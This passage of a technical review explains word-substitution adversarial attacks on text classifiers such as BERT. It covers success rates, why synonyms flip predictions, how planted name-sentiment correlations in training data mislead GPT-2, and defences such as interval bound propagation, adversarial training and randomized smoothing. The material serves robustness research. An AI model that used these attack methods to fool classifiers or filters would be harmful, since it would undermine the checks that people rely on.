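Each column covers 100 texts, cut to at most 100 words for IMDB, 49 for AG News and 25 for SST. For most texts where the search could change the prediction by replacing four words, replacing just one word also seems to be enough. The figures for replacing several words are less reliable because La Malfa and colleagues sampled combinations at random instead of trying them all.

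When the network used word vectors learned for the task, the search found a single-word replacement that changed the prediction for only 6.0% of the IMDB reviews, compared with 39.7% when it used GloVe. The candidate replacements also came from the network's word vectors, so changing the vectors changed both the classifier and the list of candidates. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from each change.

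### How the number of candidates and the flip rate combine

Suppose that a text has M single replacements and that each flips the prediction with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^M, so the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

Even a small p can then give a high success rate. If p = 0.5%, so that one replacement in 200 changes the prediction, the success rate is 22% for M = 49, about the size of the largest SST set in Huang and colleagues' experiment. With the same p, and so an equally sensitive classifier, it is 87% for M = 400, which is close to the number of replacements that people would accept in a 234-word review.

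La Malfa and colleagues' results imply that the words whose replacement can flip a prediction are concentrated in certain texts. In their IMDB reviews, 5.1% of the words had a flipping replacement. If these words were scattered at random over reviews of 100 words, 99.5% of the reviews (1 − 0.949¹⁰⁰) would contain at least one, but only 39.7% did. In AG News, 10.8% of the words had a flipping replacement. The same calculation with 37 words per item gives 98.5%, but the observed share was 22.4%. In the AG News items with at least one such word, nearly half of the words (10.8/22.4 = 48%) had a flipping replacement.

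There are three reasons to expect this. All the replacements in a text start from the same margin, so if the text is near the boundary between two classes, many of them may change the prediction. All the substitutes for one word remove that word, so if the prediction depended on "found", then "discovered", "located" and "spotted" may all change it. Substitutes that lie close together in the classifier's own embedding tend to have similar effects, so the tenth neighbour adds less new risk of changing the prediction than the first.

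Clustering lowers the share of texts with a flip when the average p stays the same. If p is 5% in a tenth of the texts and zero in the rest, the average is still 0.5%, but with 49 replacements per text, 9% of the texts would have a flip instead of 22%. With 400, the share would be 10% instead of 87%, and adding more replacements could not raise it. If flips are independent within each text, the formula gives the highest possible share for a given average p and M. Positive dependence within a text usually lowers the share further.

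It is risky to infer from a success rate how prediction flips are spread across texts. A rate of 10% might mean that nearly every text has a small chance of a flip, or that a tenth of the texts have many flips and the rest have none. To tell these apart, a study has to report the share of replacements that flip the prediction in each text.

### Comparing success rates

Success rates measured with different candidate sets differ in M, and usually in p as well. Looser limits add more words, and the added words tend to be worse substitutes. They change the meaning more, so they are more likely to change the prediction. Both effects come from the choice of candidates, so they are not evidence about the classifier.

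Different attacks can flip very different shares of the same classifier's predictions. Singh and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks on a BERT classifier for MR that had an accuracy of 84.2%. A2T, which uses counter-fitted neighbours, lowered the accuracy to 59.8%, flipping 29% of the correctly classified snippets. BAE, which uses BERT's predictions, lowered it to 36.5% (57% flipped), and their own attack, which picks words to suit the surrounding text, lowered it to 19.5% (77% flipped). Part of the difference comes from the number of words changed, which averaged 12.0% of the text for A2T, 13.7% for BAE and 20.7% for Singh and colleagues' attack. But BAE flipped almost twice as many snippets as A2T while changing nearly the same amount of text.

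Studies that use the same attack may still test it differently. BAE changed BERT's prediction on 57% of MR snippets in Singh and colleagues' tests and on 41.3% in Xu and colleagues' tests. The two teams trained their classifiers separately, and Xu and colleagues counted only successes with a sentence similarity above 0.8. Comparing classifiers requires the same texts, candidate sets, limits and search, preferably an exhaustive search at b = 1.

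Some studies apply one change to every text and compare accuracy before and after, rather than measuring robust accuracy. This comparison can hide changed predictions, because answers that the change corrects cancel out answers that it spoils. *perturber* (2026) describes a software library for making such changes and tests it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Swapping easily confused words left each model's overall accuracy almost the same but changed around fifty of its answers.

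When a model scores texts without sorting them into classes, a change in score doesn't have to exceed a margin to count as a failure. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) counts a failure whenever a single change gives a text a higher score than the original, however small the difference. By this standard, words proposed by a language model still caused high failure rates after training meant to prevent such failures. Many of these failures may be harmless, because the new word can fit the context well and raise the score only slightly.

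## Why a classifier treats near-synonyms differently

A neural network represents "found" and "discovered" as two different lists of numbers, and ordinary training does not require it to treat them alike. The effect of swapping the words depends on how far apart the two lists are and how steeply the network's scores change between them.

### Gradient and distance

The margin, m, is easiest to measure in the raw scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. With two classes, a raw margin of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or 82%, for the predicted class.

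Let v be the vector of the original word and v′ the vector of its substitute. The gradient ∇m points in the direction in which moving v raises the margin fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. For a short step,

m(v′) − m(v) ≈ ∇m · (v′ − v) = ‖∇m‖ ‖v′ − v‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the step from one word to the other. By this estimate, the margin can change by at most the product of the two lengths. If the gradient has length 4 and the words are 0.45 apart, the limit is 4 × 0.45 = 1.8, which is enough to overturn a margin of 1.5. A step directly against the gradient would leave a margin of −0.3, and the probability of the original class would fall from 82% to 43%.

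Most steps change the margin by much less. In this example, a step flips the prediction only if it lies within 34° of the direction opposite the gradient. In 300 dimensions, the cosine between a random step and that direction typically has a magnitude of about 0.06, which would change the margin by only 0.1. So if the differences between close words pointed in random directions, they would rarely flip a prediction. A flip is much more likely when the difference between two words lines up with a direction the network has learned to be sensitive to.

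The estimate is good enough to rank substitutes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, built an attack that uses the gradient of the training loss to compute this product for every synonym of every word, then makes the swap with the largest product. One gradient calculation replaces a separate run of the classifier for each synonym. The attack was about 20 times faster than the fastest earlier one and similarly effective.

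The gradient estimate is less reliable for telling whether a particular swap will flip the prediction. Xu and colleagues used a similar estimate to search for flips, but they still ran the classifier to confirm each one. In the same computing time, they found more flips by calculating the gradient with the original word blanked out than with it left in place. This may be because the probability of the correct class hardly changes near the original word when the classifier is already confident, so the gradient there poorly predicts the effect of a larger change.

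### Close in one space, far apart in another

The example assumes that the two words are 0.45 apart in the classifier's own vectors. Tests usually measure the distance in a counter-fitted embedding, which the classifier never uses. The networks of Jia and colleagues started from GloVe vectors and passed each one through an extra trained layer, so two neighbours in the counter-fitted space could end up almost any distance apart in the classifier's vectors.

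If the classifier's vectors for "found" and "discovered" are 3 apart, a gradient of length 0.5 can overturn the margin of 1.5. This network is only an eighth as steep as the one in the first example, yet its prediction may be just as easy to flip. A small d_max in the counter-fitted space therefore does not limit the size of the step inside the classifier. The linear estimate also gets worse as the step gets longer.

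One remedy might be to use counter-fitted vectors in the classifier itself. When La Malfa and colleagues tried this with vectors of few dimensions, the distance within which they could prove a prediction safe increased by up to 100%. The benefit was smaller for vectors with many dimensions, which are more common.

Compared with GloVe vectors of the same size, vectors learned for the task lowered the share of texts where replacing one word flipped the prediction on SST, from 81.1% to 52.2%, but raised it on AG News, from 22.4% to 50.0%. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that sentiment training puts "good" near "nice", while GloVe puts it near "bad". That fits the drop on SST but does not explain the rise on AG News.

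Swapping the same two synonyms can change the prediction for one text but not another, because the rest of the text determines both the margin and the gradient. La Malfa and colleagues found that predictions were harder to flip for texts with several strongly positive or negative words. They also found that recurrent networks, but not convolutional networks, were more sensitive to changes in the first few words of a text.

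### Words as evidence for a label

Training adjusts a network to predict the labels of its examples, using any cue that helps. A word that occurs more often with one label is such a cue, so training tends to make it raise that label's score whatever the sentence means. Xu and colleagues found that inserting "online" into business stories repeatedly led a classifier to label them as technology news. The word presumably appears more often in technology stories, but a report on a retailer's online sales is still business news.

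The simplest classifier of this kind gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. If the two labels are equally common and each word counts as independent evidence, the best weight for a word w is

ln [P(positive | w) / P(negative | w)].

Replacing one word with another then changes the margin by the difference between their weights, regardless of the context. Suppose 50% of the training reviews containing "found" are positive, compared with 60% of those containing "discovered". Replacing "found" with "discovered" adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, to the margin in favour of "positive". For the swap to overturn a margin of 1.5 in favour of "negative", 82% of the reviews with the new word would have to be positive. So a word mildly correlated with a label should flip only predictions with small margins, unless the network gives the word more weight than the data justify.

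Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that a task requiring language understanding should contain no such correlations at all. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and does not judge a review by that word alone. They also model how the correlations get into a dataset. Suppose that a word is equally common with both labels, but that people who come across it in a negative example discard the example with probability r and pick another. The positive share of the examples with that word becomes

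1/(2 − r),

which is 67% for r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the share back to 50%. It only makes the imbalance easier to detect, and probably easier for a network to learn.

To find these words, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share p̂ of a label among the n occurrences of a word with the share p₀ expected by chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3, and after a correction for testing 28,000 words the threshold is a z of about 5. A word that occurs 9,000 times and has one label in 36% of cases passes with a z of 5.4, while a word that occurs ten times and has one label in 70% of cases fails with a z of 2.5. Many SNLI words pass, including some that seem unrelated to any label. "For" and "to" have the strongest association with the neutral label, and "there" has the strongest with entailment, the label for a hypothesis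 that follows from its premise.

Gardner and colleagues then gave a classifier trained on SNLI single words on their own. For each label, they compared the 50 most associated words with the 50 least associated. The label's average probability was higher for the most associated words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The difference was only 2.2 points with a different model and a dataset about a hundredth of the size. These inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the words may have less influence in a full sentence.

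Not everyone agrees that every such correlation is a fault. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) questions whether they all have the same status, and Gardner and colleagues themselves accept that using "amazing" helps if the only goal is to sort reviews accurately. For synonym substitution, though, the difference between two words' weights is what matters. A positive weight for "amazing" is reasonable, but a very different weight for a word with the same meaning is hard to justify.

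### From correlation to reliance

A classifier does not necessarily depend on a correlation in its training data. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but a network trained on MNLI might still base its predictions on the sentences' meaning. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for this dependence by having a language model make small edits meant to remove a suspicious pattern but keep the correct label. It then measures how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern drops. In a check of 100 edited texts, the correct label was unchanged in 94.

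BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns tested on MNLI, and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by three patterns that BERT relied on, all associated with contradiction. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10.01, much higher than that of "never", but neither model depended on it. The strength of a correlation is therefore a poor predictor of how much a given model uses it.

Their results on sentiment are more surprising. Of the word patterns most associated with a label, 13 were common enough to test (five on SST-2 and eight on IMDB), and BERT relied on none of them. Removing a pattern lowered the probability of its label by an average of only 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words express what the classifier is supposed to detect. That explains why the words correlate with the label, but not why removing them has so little effect.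 More likely, the edited review expresses the same sentiment in other words, and BERT usually recognises it.

This need not conflict with the high success rates of attacks. The average effect of a natural rewording can be close to zero even if a few of the hundreds of possible swaps have a large effect, and an attack searches for those few. The sentiment test also covers only one training run of one model.

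Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) give more direct evidence in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They planted correlations between actors' names and sentiment in short extracts from IMDB reviews, putting one actor's name into some positive examples and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the 24,862 training examples. After training, GPT-2 correctly classified 84.1% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54.3% with the "negative" actor's name. Putting the "positive" actor's name into negative reviews lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%.

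The researchers had picked the actors arbitrarily, so the names did not change what the reviews meant. The training data had created the association. When the names appeared in 1% of the training examples, GPT-2 misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor. An imperfect correlation also reduced accuracy, which fell by 4 points when the names appeared in 0.1% of the examples and a fifth of those had the opposite label.

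Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect inside the network. They ran a review with the "negative" actor's name, then replaced some internal values with those from a run with a neutral name to see which changed the output. An early layer turned the name into features associated with a label. A few attention heads, the components that move information between positions, then carried this information to the end of the text, where GPT-2 makes its prediction. Copying just this pathway reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews. Switching off the heads reduced the average drop for both labels from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than a point.

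So the name pushed the prediction toward a label largely on its own, before the network had combined it with the rest of the review. "Discovered" may work the same way, but an actor's name is an unusually simple case because it has no synonyms and appears in far less varied contexts than ordinary words do.

Researchers also look for such words with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity at each token using a few features out of thousands. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that uses 6,144 features, eight of which are active for each token. The tool ranks the features by the classifier's predictions and errors on the texts that activate them.

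*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports an example from a dataset of human and AI-written texts. One sparse autoencoder feature ranked a random AI text above a random human one 82% of the time, although it responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A simple logistic regression revealed the same flaw in the dataset, so the sparse autoencoder wasn't needed to find it. With either method, someone would still have to edit the texts to prove that a classifier depends on this difference.

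### Rare substitutes

A classifier might also fail on a substitute because the word was rare in its training data. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted how often the original words and their substitutes occur in the training data. They ran four attacks on RoBERTa. Two were simple baselines that replace randomly chosen words with WordNet synonyms. One picks the synonym at random, and the other picks the most damaging one.

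| | IMDB, original words | IMDB, substitutes | IMDB, accuracy after attack (%) | SST-2, original words | SST-2, substitutes | SST-2, accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonym | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 87.2 |
| Most damaging synonym | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 68.9 |
| Genetic attack | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 40.8 |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 57.4 |

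The word columns give the average natural logarithm of the number of times a word occurs. On IMDB, this average is 2.5 lower for PWWS's substitutes than for the words they replace, so the substitutes are about a twelfth as common.

All four attacks replace words with rarer ones, but the two baselines show that rarity alone does not cause most of the errors. The baselines replace words as common as those the attacks replace, and their substitutes are almost as rare. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 93.4% to only 87.3% with random synonyms, but to 41.5% with the most damaging ones. Substitutes are probably rarer in general because most synonyms of a common word are less common than the word itself.

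Rarity seems to make some difference. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that 91% of the altered texts from six attacks had a lower average word frequency than the originals, and 94% had a lower average frequency of adjacent word pairs. In one example, "stunning" replaced "impressed" in a sentence saying children would not "be impressed by" a film. "Stunning" is the more common word in the training data, but "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occur there. Lu and colleagues also substituted words at random in IMDB reviews. A convolutional network became less confident in the correct label when the substitutions lowered these frequencies, but stayed about as confident when they raised them.

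According to *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), people also tend to substitute rarer words, but the difference in frequency is much smaller than in automated attacks. Frequency dropped in both successful and unsuccessful attempts, so choosing a rarer word did not guarantee success. In the earlier experiment, people had changed the prediction in about half of their attempts, apparently without needing the kind of swap that automated attacks make, such as "galling" for "annoying".

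Mozes and colleagues tried a more direct test by allowing only substitutes that were as common as the original word. The attacks became much less successful, but they also had fewer candidates to choose from, so either change could be responsible. A fair comparison would use an attack with no frequency restriction but equally few candidates for each word.

Rarity and label correlation are also hard to separate. In a dataset with two equally common labels, a word that is unrelated to either label and occurs four times has a one-in-eight chance of having the same label every time. A network can learn to treat this coincidence as evidence for the label. Gardner and colleagues' test would miss it, because four occurrences are far too few to reach the threshold.

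### Confident predictions also flip

Flips matter more because they also affect texts that the classifier found easy. Jia and colleagues' convolutional network had given the correct class a probability above 70% in 92% of the reviews that the genetic attack flipped. The figure was 87% for a network that had also trained on randomly altered reviews, but only 14% for one trained specifically to resist substitutions.

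The 92% could simply mean that the ordinary network is confident about most reviews, since the attack flipped about nine in ten of its correct predictions, lowering its accuracy from 89% to 8%. Still, even if every prediction that survived was a confident one, the attack must have flipped roughly 90% of the confident predictions. The network trained to resist substitutions lost only about 7% of its correct predictions, and it had been unsure about most of those before the attack.

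With two classes, however, a probability of 70% corresponds to a raw margin of only 0.85, well below the 1.5 in the first example. A probability of 99% corresponds to a margin of 4.6.

High confidence also doesn't mean that a text is far from the decision boundary, the border in the embedding space where the predicted class changes. By the linear estimate, the distance to the boundary is

m / ‖∇m‖.

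Dividing the margin by the length of the gradient gives approximately how far a word's vector must move to flip the prediction. With a margin of 1.5 and a gradient of length 4, this distance is about 0.38. With a margin of 4.6 and a gradient of length 20, it is only 0.23, so the more confident prediction is easier to flip. This is why the maximal safe radius measures a distance between words instead of relying on the classifier's probabilities.

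Several replacements that each have a small effect can together change a prediction that none of them could change alone, so confidence may offer more protection against single replacements than against several. In the three AG News items that La Malfa and colleagues show in detail, fewer words could flip the prediction when the classifier was more confident. Three items are too few to establish a pattern, and in one of them, replacing a single word still flipped a prediction made with 75% confidence.

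### Which explanation fits

There are four main ways to explain a flip, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The classifier relies on particular words | The same swap moves the margin in the same direction in most texts, toward the label that the new word accompanies in training |
| The text lies near the decision boundary | Many unrelated swaps flip the same text, and few swaps flip texts farther from the boundary |
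| The substitute is unlike the training data | Equally common substitutes cause fewer flips, and the effect of a rare word varies between networks trained from different random starting points |
| The swap changes the meaning | Readers who see only the altered text also give it a different label |

Some replacements flip a classifier's prediction because they change the meaning of the text. La Malfa and colleagues made a classifier label a favourable review as negative by replacing "many" with "worst", and the new label may well have been correct. Replacing "art" with "graffiti" in "this is art paying homage to art" is a less clear case, because some readers would take "graffiti" as an insult. But changes of meaning can't be the main explanation for Xu and colleagues' single-word flips, since most of their raters still agreed with the original label.

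The first two explanations are compatible. A swap flips a prediction when its effect is larger than the margin, so the word can determine the direction and size of the effect while the text determines how large it must be. Reliance on particular words would explain why "online" worked in story after story. Closeness to the boundary would explain why the flips in La Malfa and colleagues' tests clustered in certain texts. Rarity probably adds to the effect of some words, but the comparison between random and damaging synonyms suggests it is not the main cause.

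Reliance on particular words seems the best explanation for why one synonym flips a prediction and another, equally rare one does not, but the evidence for ordinary synonyms is still indirect. A better test would start with pairs of words that readers accept as equivalent and that are equally common in the training data. Researchers could swap them in many texts and record how far the margin moves each time, even when the prediction stays the same. They could then balance the labels of the examples containing each word, retrain the classifier and repeat the swaps. If learned associations between words and labels cause the flips, most of the effect should disappear. Eshuijs and colleagues did the reverse with actors' names, and adding the association was enough to produce the errors.

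## Training and proofs that reduce the sensitivity

Further training can make a classifier treat words such as "found" and "discovered" more alike. For some classifiers, a calculation can prove that no swap from a given list will change a prediction. Both methods usually reduce accuracy somewhat on unaltered text.

The proof is easiest for a classifier that gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights. Suppose the margin on a three-word text is 1.0, and the worst substitutes at the three positions lower it by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. Changing any two words lowers the margin by at most 0.9, so the prediction stays the same. Changing all three can lower it by 1.2, which flips the prediction.

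In general, such a classifier is safe against b replacements if its margin is larger than the sum of the b largest drops. Checking combinations is unnecessary because each word has the same effect whatever the other words are. Even a review with 10³¹ variants needs only a few hundred checks, one for each single replacement.

Training can make this classifier safer by raising the margin or shrinking the drops. It shrinks a drop by giving a word and its substitutes more similar weights, which discards useful evidence unless the words are interchangeable.

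### Interval bound propagation

In most neural networks, the effect of replacing one word depends on the other words, so the effects of several replacements can't be added together. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead calculates a limit on their combined effect. Jia et al. and Huang et al. both applied IBP to text classifiers in 2019.

The method starts by drawing a box around the vectors of a word and its substitutes. If φ(w) is the vector of word w, the sides of the box in coordinate j run from

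ℓⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ to uⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ,

taken over all the words in S(x, i). The next step carries the box through the network. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights aⱼ, adds a constant c, and applies a function that never decreases. If each input lies between ℓⱼ and uⱼ, the weighted sum lies in the range

c + Σ aⱼ(ℓⱼ + uⱼ)/2 ± Σ |aⱼ|(uⱼ − ℓⱼ)/2.

Applying the function to both ends of this range gives the range of the layer's output, which is the input range for the next layer. After the last layer, every class has a lowest and highest possible score. If the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of every other class, no allowed combination of substitutes can change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that pass this check.

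A text can fail the check even if no word swap changes the prediction, because the box also contains points that aren't words. Suppose "found" has the vector (1, 2) and "discovered" has (2, 1), and the next layer adds the two coordinates. Both words give 3, so swapping them has no effect. But each coordinate in the box can take any value from 1 to 2, so the calculated range for the sum is 2 to 4.

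This error grows in deep networks because each layer puts a new box around the output of the previous one. For example, if a layer turns x and y into x + y and x − y, two such layers in a row give 2x and 2y, so the true ranges double. IBP treats x + y and x − y as unrelated and doubles the ranges at each layer, which makes them four times as wide after two layers, or twice the true width. After twelve layers, they are 64 times the true width. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, note that the bounds can loosen exponentially with depth, and that IBP is therefore poorly suited to Transformers, the family of deep networks that includes BERT.

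Training can tighten the bounds. Let L be the ordinary training loss on a text, and L_worst the loss if every class had its least favourable score within the calculated range. Robust training minimises

(1 − λ)L + λL_worst,

where λ sets the weight of the worst case. Jia and colleagues begin with tiny boxes and enlarge them as training proceeds. Using full-sized boxes from the start cost 5 points of certified accuracy.

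They also let the network transform each word vector before drawing the box, so it can learn to arrange substitutes in a shape that a box fits well. Without this step, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2%. A classifier that gives every review the same label would do about as well, since no substitution can change its prediction and half of the reviews have that label.

These boxes allow every word in a text to change at once, which is much more than a single-substitution test needs. Huang and colleagues instead compute bounds for a budget of b substitutions. For b = 1, they run every one-word variant through the first layer and record the smallest and largest value of each output. For b = 2, they first move each variant twice as far from the original text x. If two swaps shift the input by d₁ and d₂, making both gives x + d₁ + d₂. This point lies halfway between x + 2d₁ and x + 2d₂, so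 the bounds cover it too.

The starting word vectors also affect how many sentences can be certified. When Huang and colleagues replaced GloVe with counter-fitted vectors, the share of SST sentences they could certify at b = 1 rose by up to 33.2%, even without robust training.

### Accuracy gained and lost

Jia and colleagues compared IBP training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training texts with their original labels. They made four copies of each text by replacing words with randomly chosen substitutes.

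| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network, under attack | 7.9 | 35.2 | 75.0 |
| IMDB, convolutional network, certified | 0.1 | 0.3 | 74.2 |
| IMDB, recurrent network, under attack | 6.9 | 33.0 | 64.7 |
| IMDB, recurrent network, certified | 0.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| SNLI, simple network that sums word vectors, under attack | 40.5 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
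| SNLI, simple network that sums word vectors, certified | 2.3 | 7.7 | 72.7 |

The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy, which may be too low, and the accuracy under the genetic attack, which may be too high because the attack can miss word changes that flip the prediction. For the convolutional network with IBP training, the two figures differ by less than one point. For the ordinary network, the certified accuracy is 0.1%, mainly because the bounds are loose.

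Data augmentation did much better on SNLI than on IMDB, probably because SNLI's short hypotheses have few variants. Four random copies of a long review are a tiny sample of its variants and unlikely to include the most damaging ones. Using as many as 64 copies didn't bring accuracy under attack close to that of IBP training.

The price of IBP training was lower accuracy on unaltered text, which fell from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the simple network on SNLI. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often someone attacks the classifier. If a share p of the IMDB reviews comes from an attacker, IBP training gives more correct answers overall when

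0.81(1 − p) + 0.75p > 0.89(1 − p) + 0.079p,

which is true when p is above about 11%. For the simple network on SNLI, the threshold is about 10%.

These thresholds apply to an attacker who can change as many words as the genetic attack does. The benefit is less clear when the attacker can change only one word. IBP training almost eliminated the flips that required many word changes, but the remaining flips needed only a couple.

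The lost accuracy may be due to limits of the training method rather than to the classifier needing the differences between substitutes. The network with IBP training classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, less than the ordinary network achieved on new reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the loss.

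Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) takes two to four times as long as ordinary training, but checking the trained model is fast. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the classifier as it learns and trains it on the resulting texts with their original labels, instead of adding randomly altered copies. Huang and colleagues compared this with the other methods on SST, where they could check every variant with up to three changes.

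| Accuracy on SST (%) | Words, unaltered text | Words, exhaustive search | Characters, unaltered text | Characters, HotFlip | Characters, exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.8 | 69.8 | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Data augmentation | 85.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial training | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| IBP training | 81.7 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

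For word substitutions, adversarial training gained 4.8 points, compared with 6.7 for IBP training, without losing any accuracy on unaltered text. By the same calculation as before, IBP training is the better choice only if more than about 63% of the sentences come from an attacker. There are so few synonyms per sentence that an ordinary search during training finds most of the damaging swaps.

The results are very different for typing errors, which allow far more variants. The adversarially trained network looked slightly better than the IBP-trained one against HotFlip, the attack used in training. But an exhaustive search cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 25.8%, while the IBP-trained network stayed at 73.1%. Testing a defence only against the attack used to train it can therefore make it look much more robust than it is.

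Adversarial training also works for BERT, although running an attack on many training texts is slow. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces a faster attack, A2T. It ranks the words with a single gradient calculation, whereas TextFooler runs the classifier once per word. A2T also uses a smaller sentence encoder. It took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Before each round of training, Yoo and Qi add altered texts equal in number to 20% of the training set.

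This training lowered the success rate of A2T by up to 70% and usually made four other attacks less successful. The retrained BERT correctly classified more than 70% of the altered IMDB and Yelp texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT. This is a fairly easy test, because the attack had chosen those alterations to fool the ordinary BERT rather than the retrained one.

Training with A2T sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered text. A variant that took its replacement words from BERT's predictions tended to lower that accuracy, probably because the original labels were no longer correct for some of the altered texts.

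### Retraining with single-word changes

Xu and colleagues adapted adversarial training to their single-word test, in which the new word need not be a synonym. In half of each training batch, they replace one word with the most harmful word, which they identify using the gradient. For the other half, they choose at random whether to leave the text unaltered, insert a random word, or insert a word that is more than 2.7 times as frequent in some other class. The labels stay the same in both halves.

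| BERT (%) | AG News | MR | SST-2 | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word attack success, ordinary training | 82.7 | 93.5 | 82.1 | 92.1 |
| Single-word attack success, random replacements | 66.2 | 84.2 | 77.9 | 89.2 |
| Single-word attack success, A2T training | 62.7 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 87.3 |
| Single-word attack success, single-word retraining | 33.7 | 61.8 | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| Accuracy on unaltered text, ordinary training | 93.7 | 87.7 | 80.6 | 94.5 |
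| Accuracy on unaltered text, single-word retraining | 94.3 | 87.5 | 79.3 | 93.7 |

On AG News, the attack's success rate fell by 49 points with no loss of accuracy. On MR, it fell by only 32 points, and changing a single word could still change the prediction for most of the snippets. For DistilBERT, the rate didn't fall on MR (73.2% before and 73.4% after), but it fell by 12 to 47 points on the other three datasets.

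BERT may have partly memorised the MR training snippets, which would help explain the weaker result on that dataset. After retraining, the share of word and snippet pairings that could flip the prediction fell from 13.6% to 0.2% on training snippets, but only from 22.8% to 16.9% on test snippets. Training on 20,000 batches of 32 texts goes through each of MR's roughly 10,000 training snippets more than 60 times, compared with about five times for each AG News item.

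Incorrect labels may also be part of the problem. An inserted word is more likely to change the correct label on MR than on AG News, and the retraining would still use the original label. That could teach BERT to ignore words that matter. If so, the damage hardly shows on unaltered snippets, where accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

### Voting over random substitutions

IBP needs access to the inside of a network and works poorly on deep networks. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by using the classifier's most common prediction across many randomly altered copies of a text. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes each copy by replacing every word with a random member of a set of related words, which may include the original word.

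The proof depends on how much these sets overlap. Suppose "found" and "discovered" each have a set of 100 words, and 90 words are in both. Swapping "found" for "discovered" in the original text can change the outcome in at most 10% of the copies. The leading class could lose 10 points and the next class gain 10, so the swap cannot change the prediction if the leading class is more than 20 points ahead.

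For b swaps with overlaps q₁, q₂, …, q_b, each class's share of the votes can change by at most

q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_b,

and the lead must be greater than 2q. Three swaps with overlaps of 90% require a lead of more than 54 points. Ye and colleagues prove that no better limit is possible for someone who knows only the vote shares of the two leading classes.

They certify texts in which every word may change, so most of the overlaps must be complete. To achieve this, they group words that are linked by chains of synonyms and give each word a set of the K nearest members of its group. If a group has no more than K members, all its words have the same set, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote.

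| Convolutional network on IMDB | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 250 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered text (%) | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 67.5 |
| Certified accuracy (%) | 65.6 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 65.1 |

Larger sets of replacement words bring the two accuracies closer together. Accuracy on unaltered reviews barely falls up to K = 100, but at K = 1,000 the random replacements include so many loosely related words that the classifier gets a third of those reviews wrong.

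On IMDB with K = 100, the network's certified accuracy was slightly higher than the 79.7% that Ye and colleagues measured for Jia and colleagues' IBP method. On Amazon reviews, the network reached 24.9% and IBP reached 14.0%. Jia and colleagues reported a lower IBP result on IMDB, 74.2%, presumably because the synonym lists differ. Comparisons of certified accuracy therefore depend on the candidate set as much as comparisons of attack success do.

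Smoothing also let Ye and colleagues certify BERT, with an accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. TextFooler had reduced the accuracy of an ordinary BERT from 91% to 20.1%. The guarantee applies to the vote, not a single run of BERT, so every prediction requires many runs. It is also statistical, because a sample of copies only estimates the vote shares.

Zhao and colleagues combine smoothing with IBP. A shallow network turns the text into a vector, and IBP bounds how far substitutions can move that vector. The method then adds random noise to the vector, a deeper network classifies the noisy versions, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The prediction is certified if that label's lead is large enough to withstand the greatest possible movement. The deeper network does not loosen the IBP bounds. The method reached a certified accuracy of 76.5% on IMDB.

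### CluCERT

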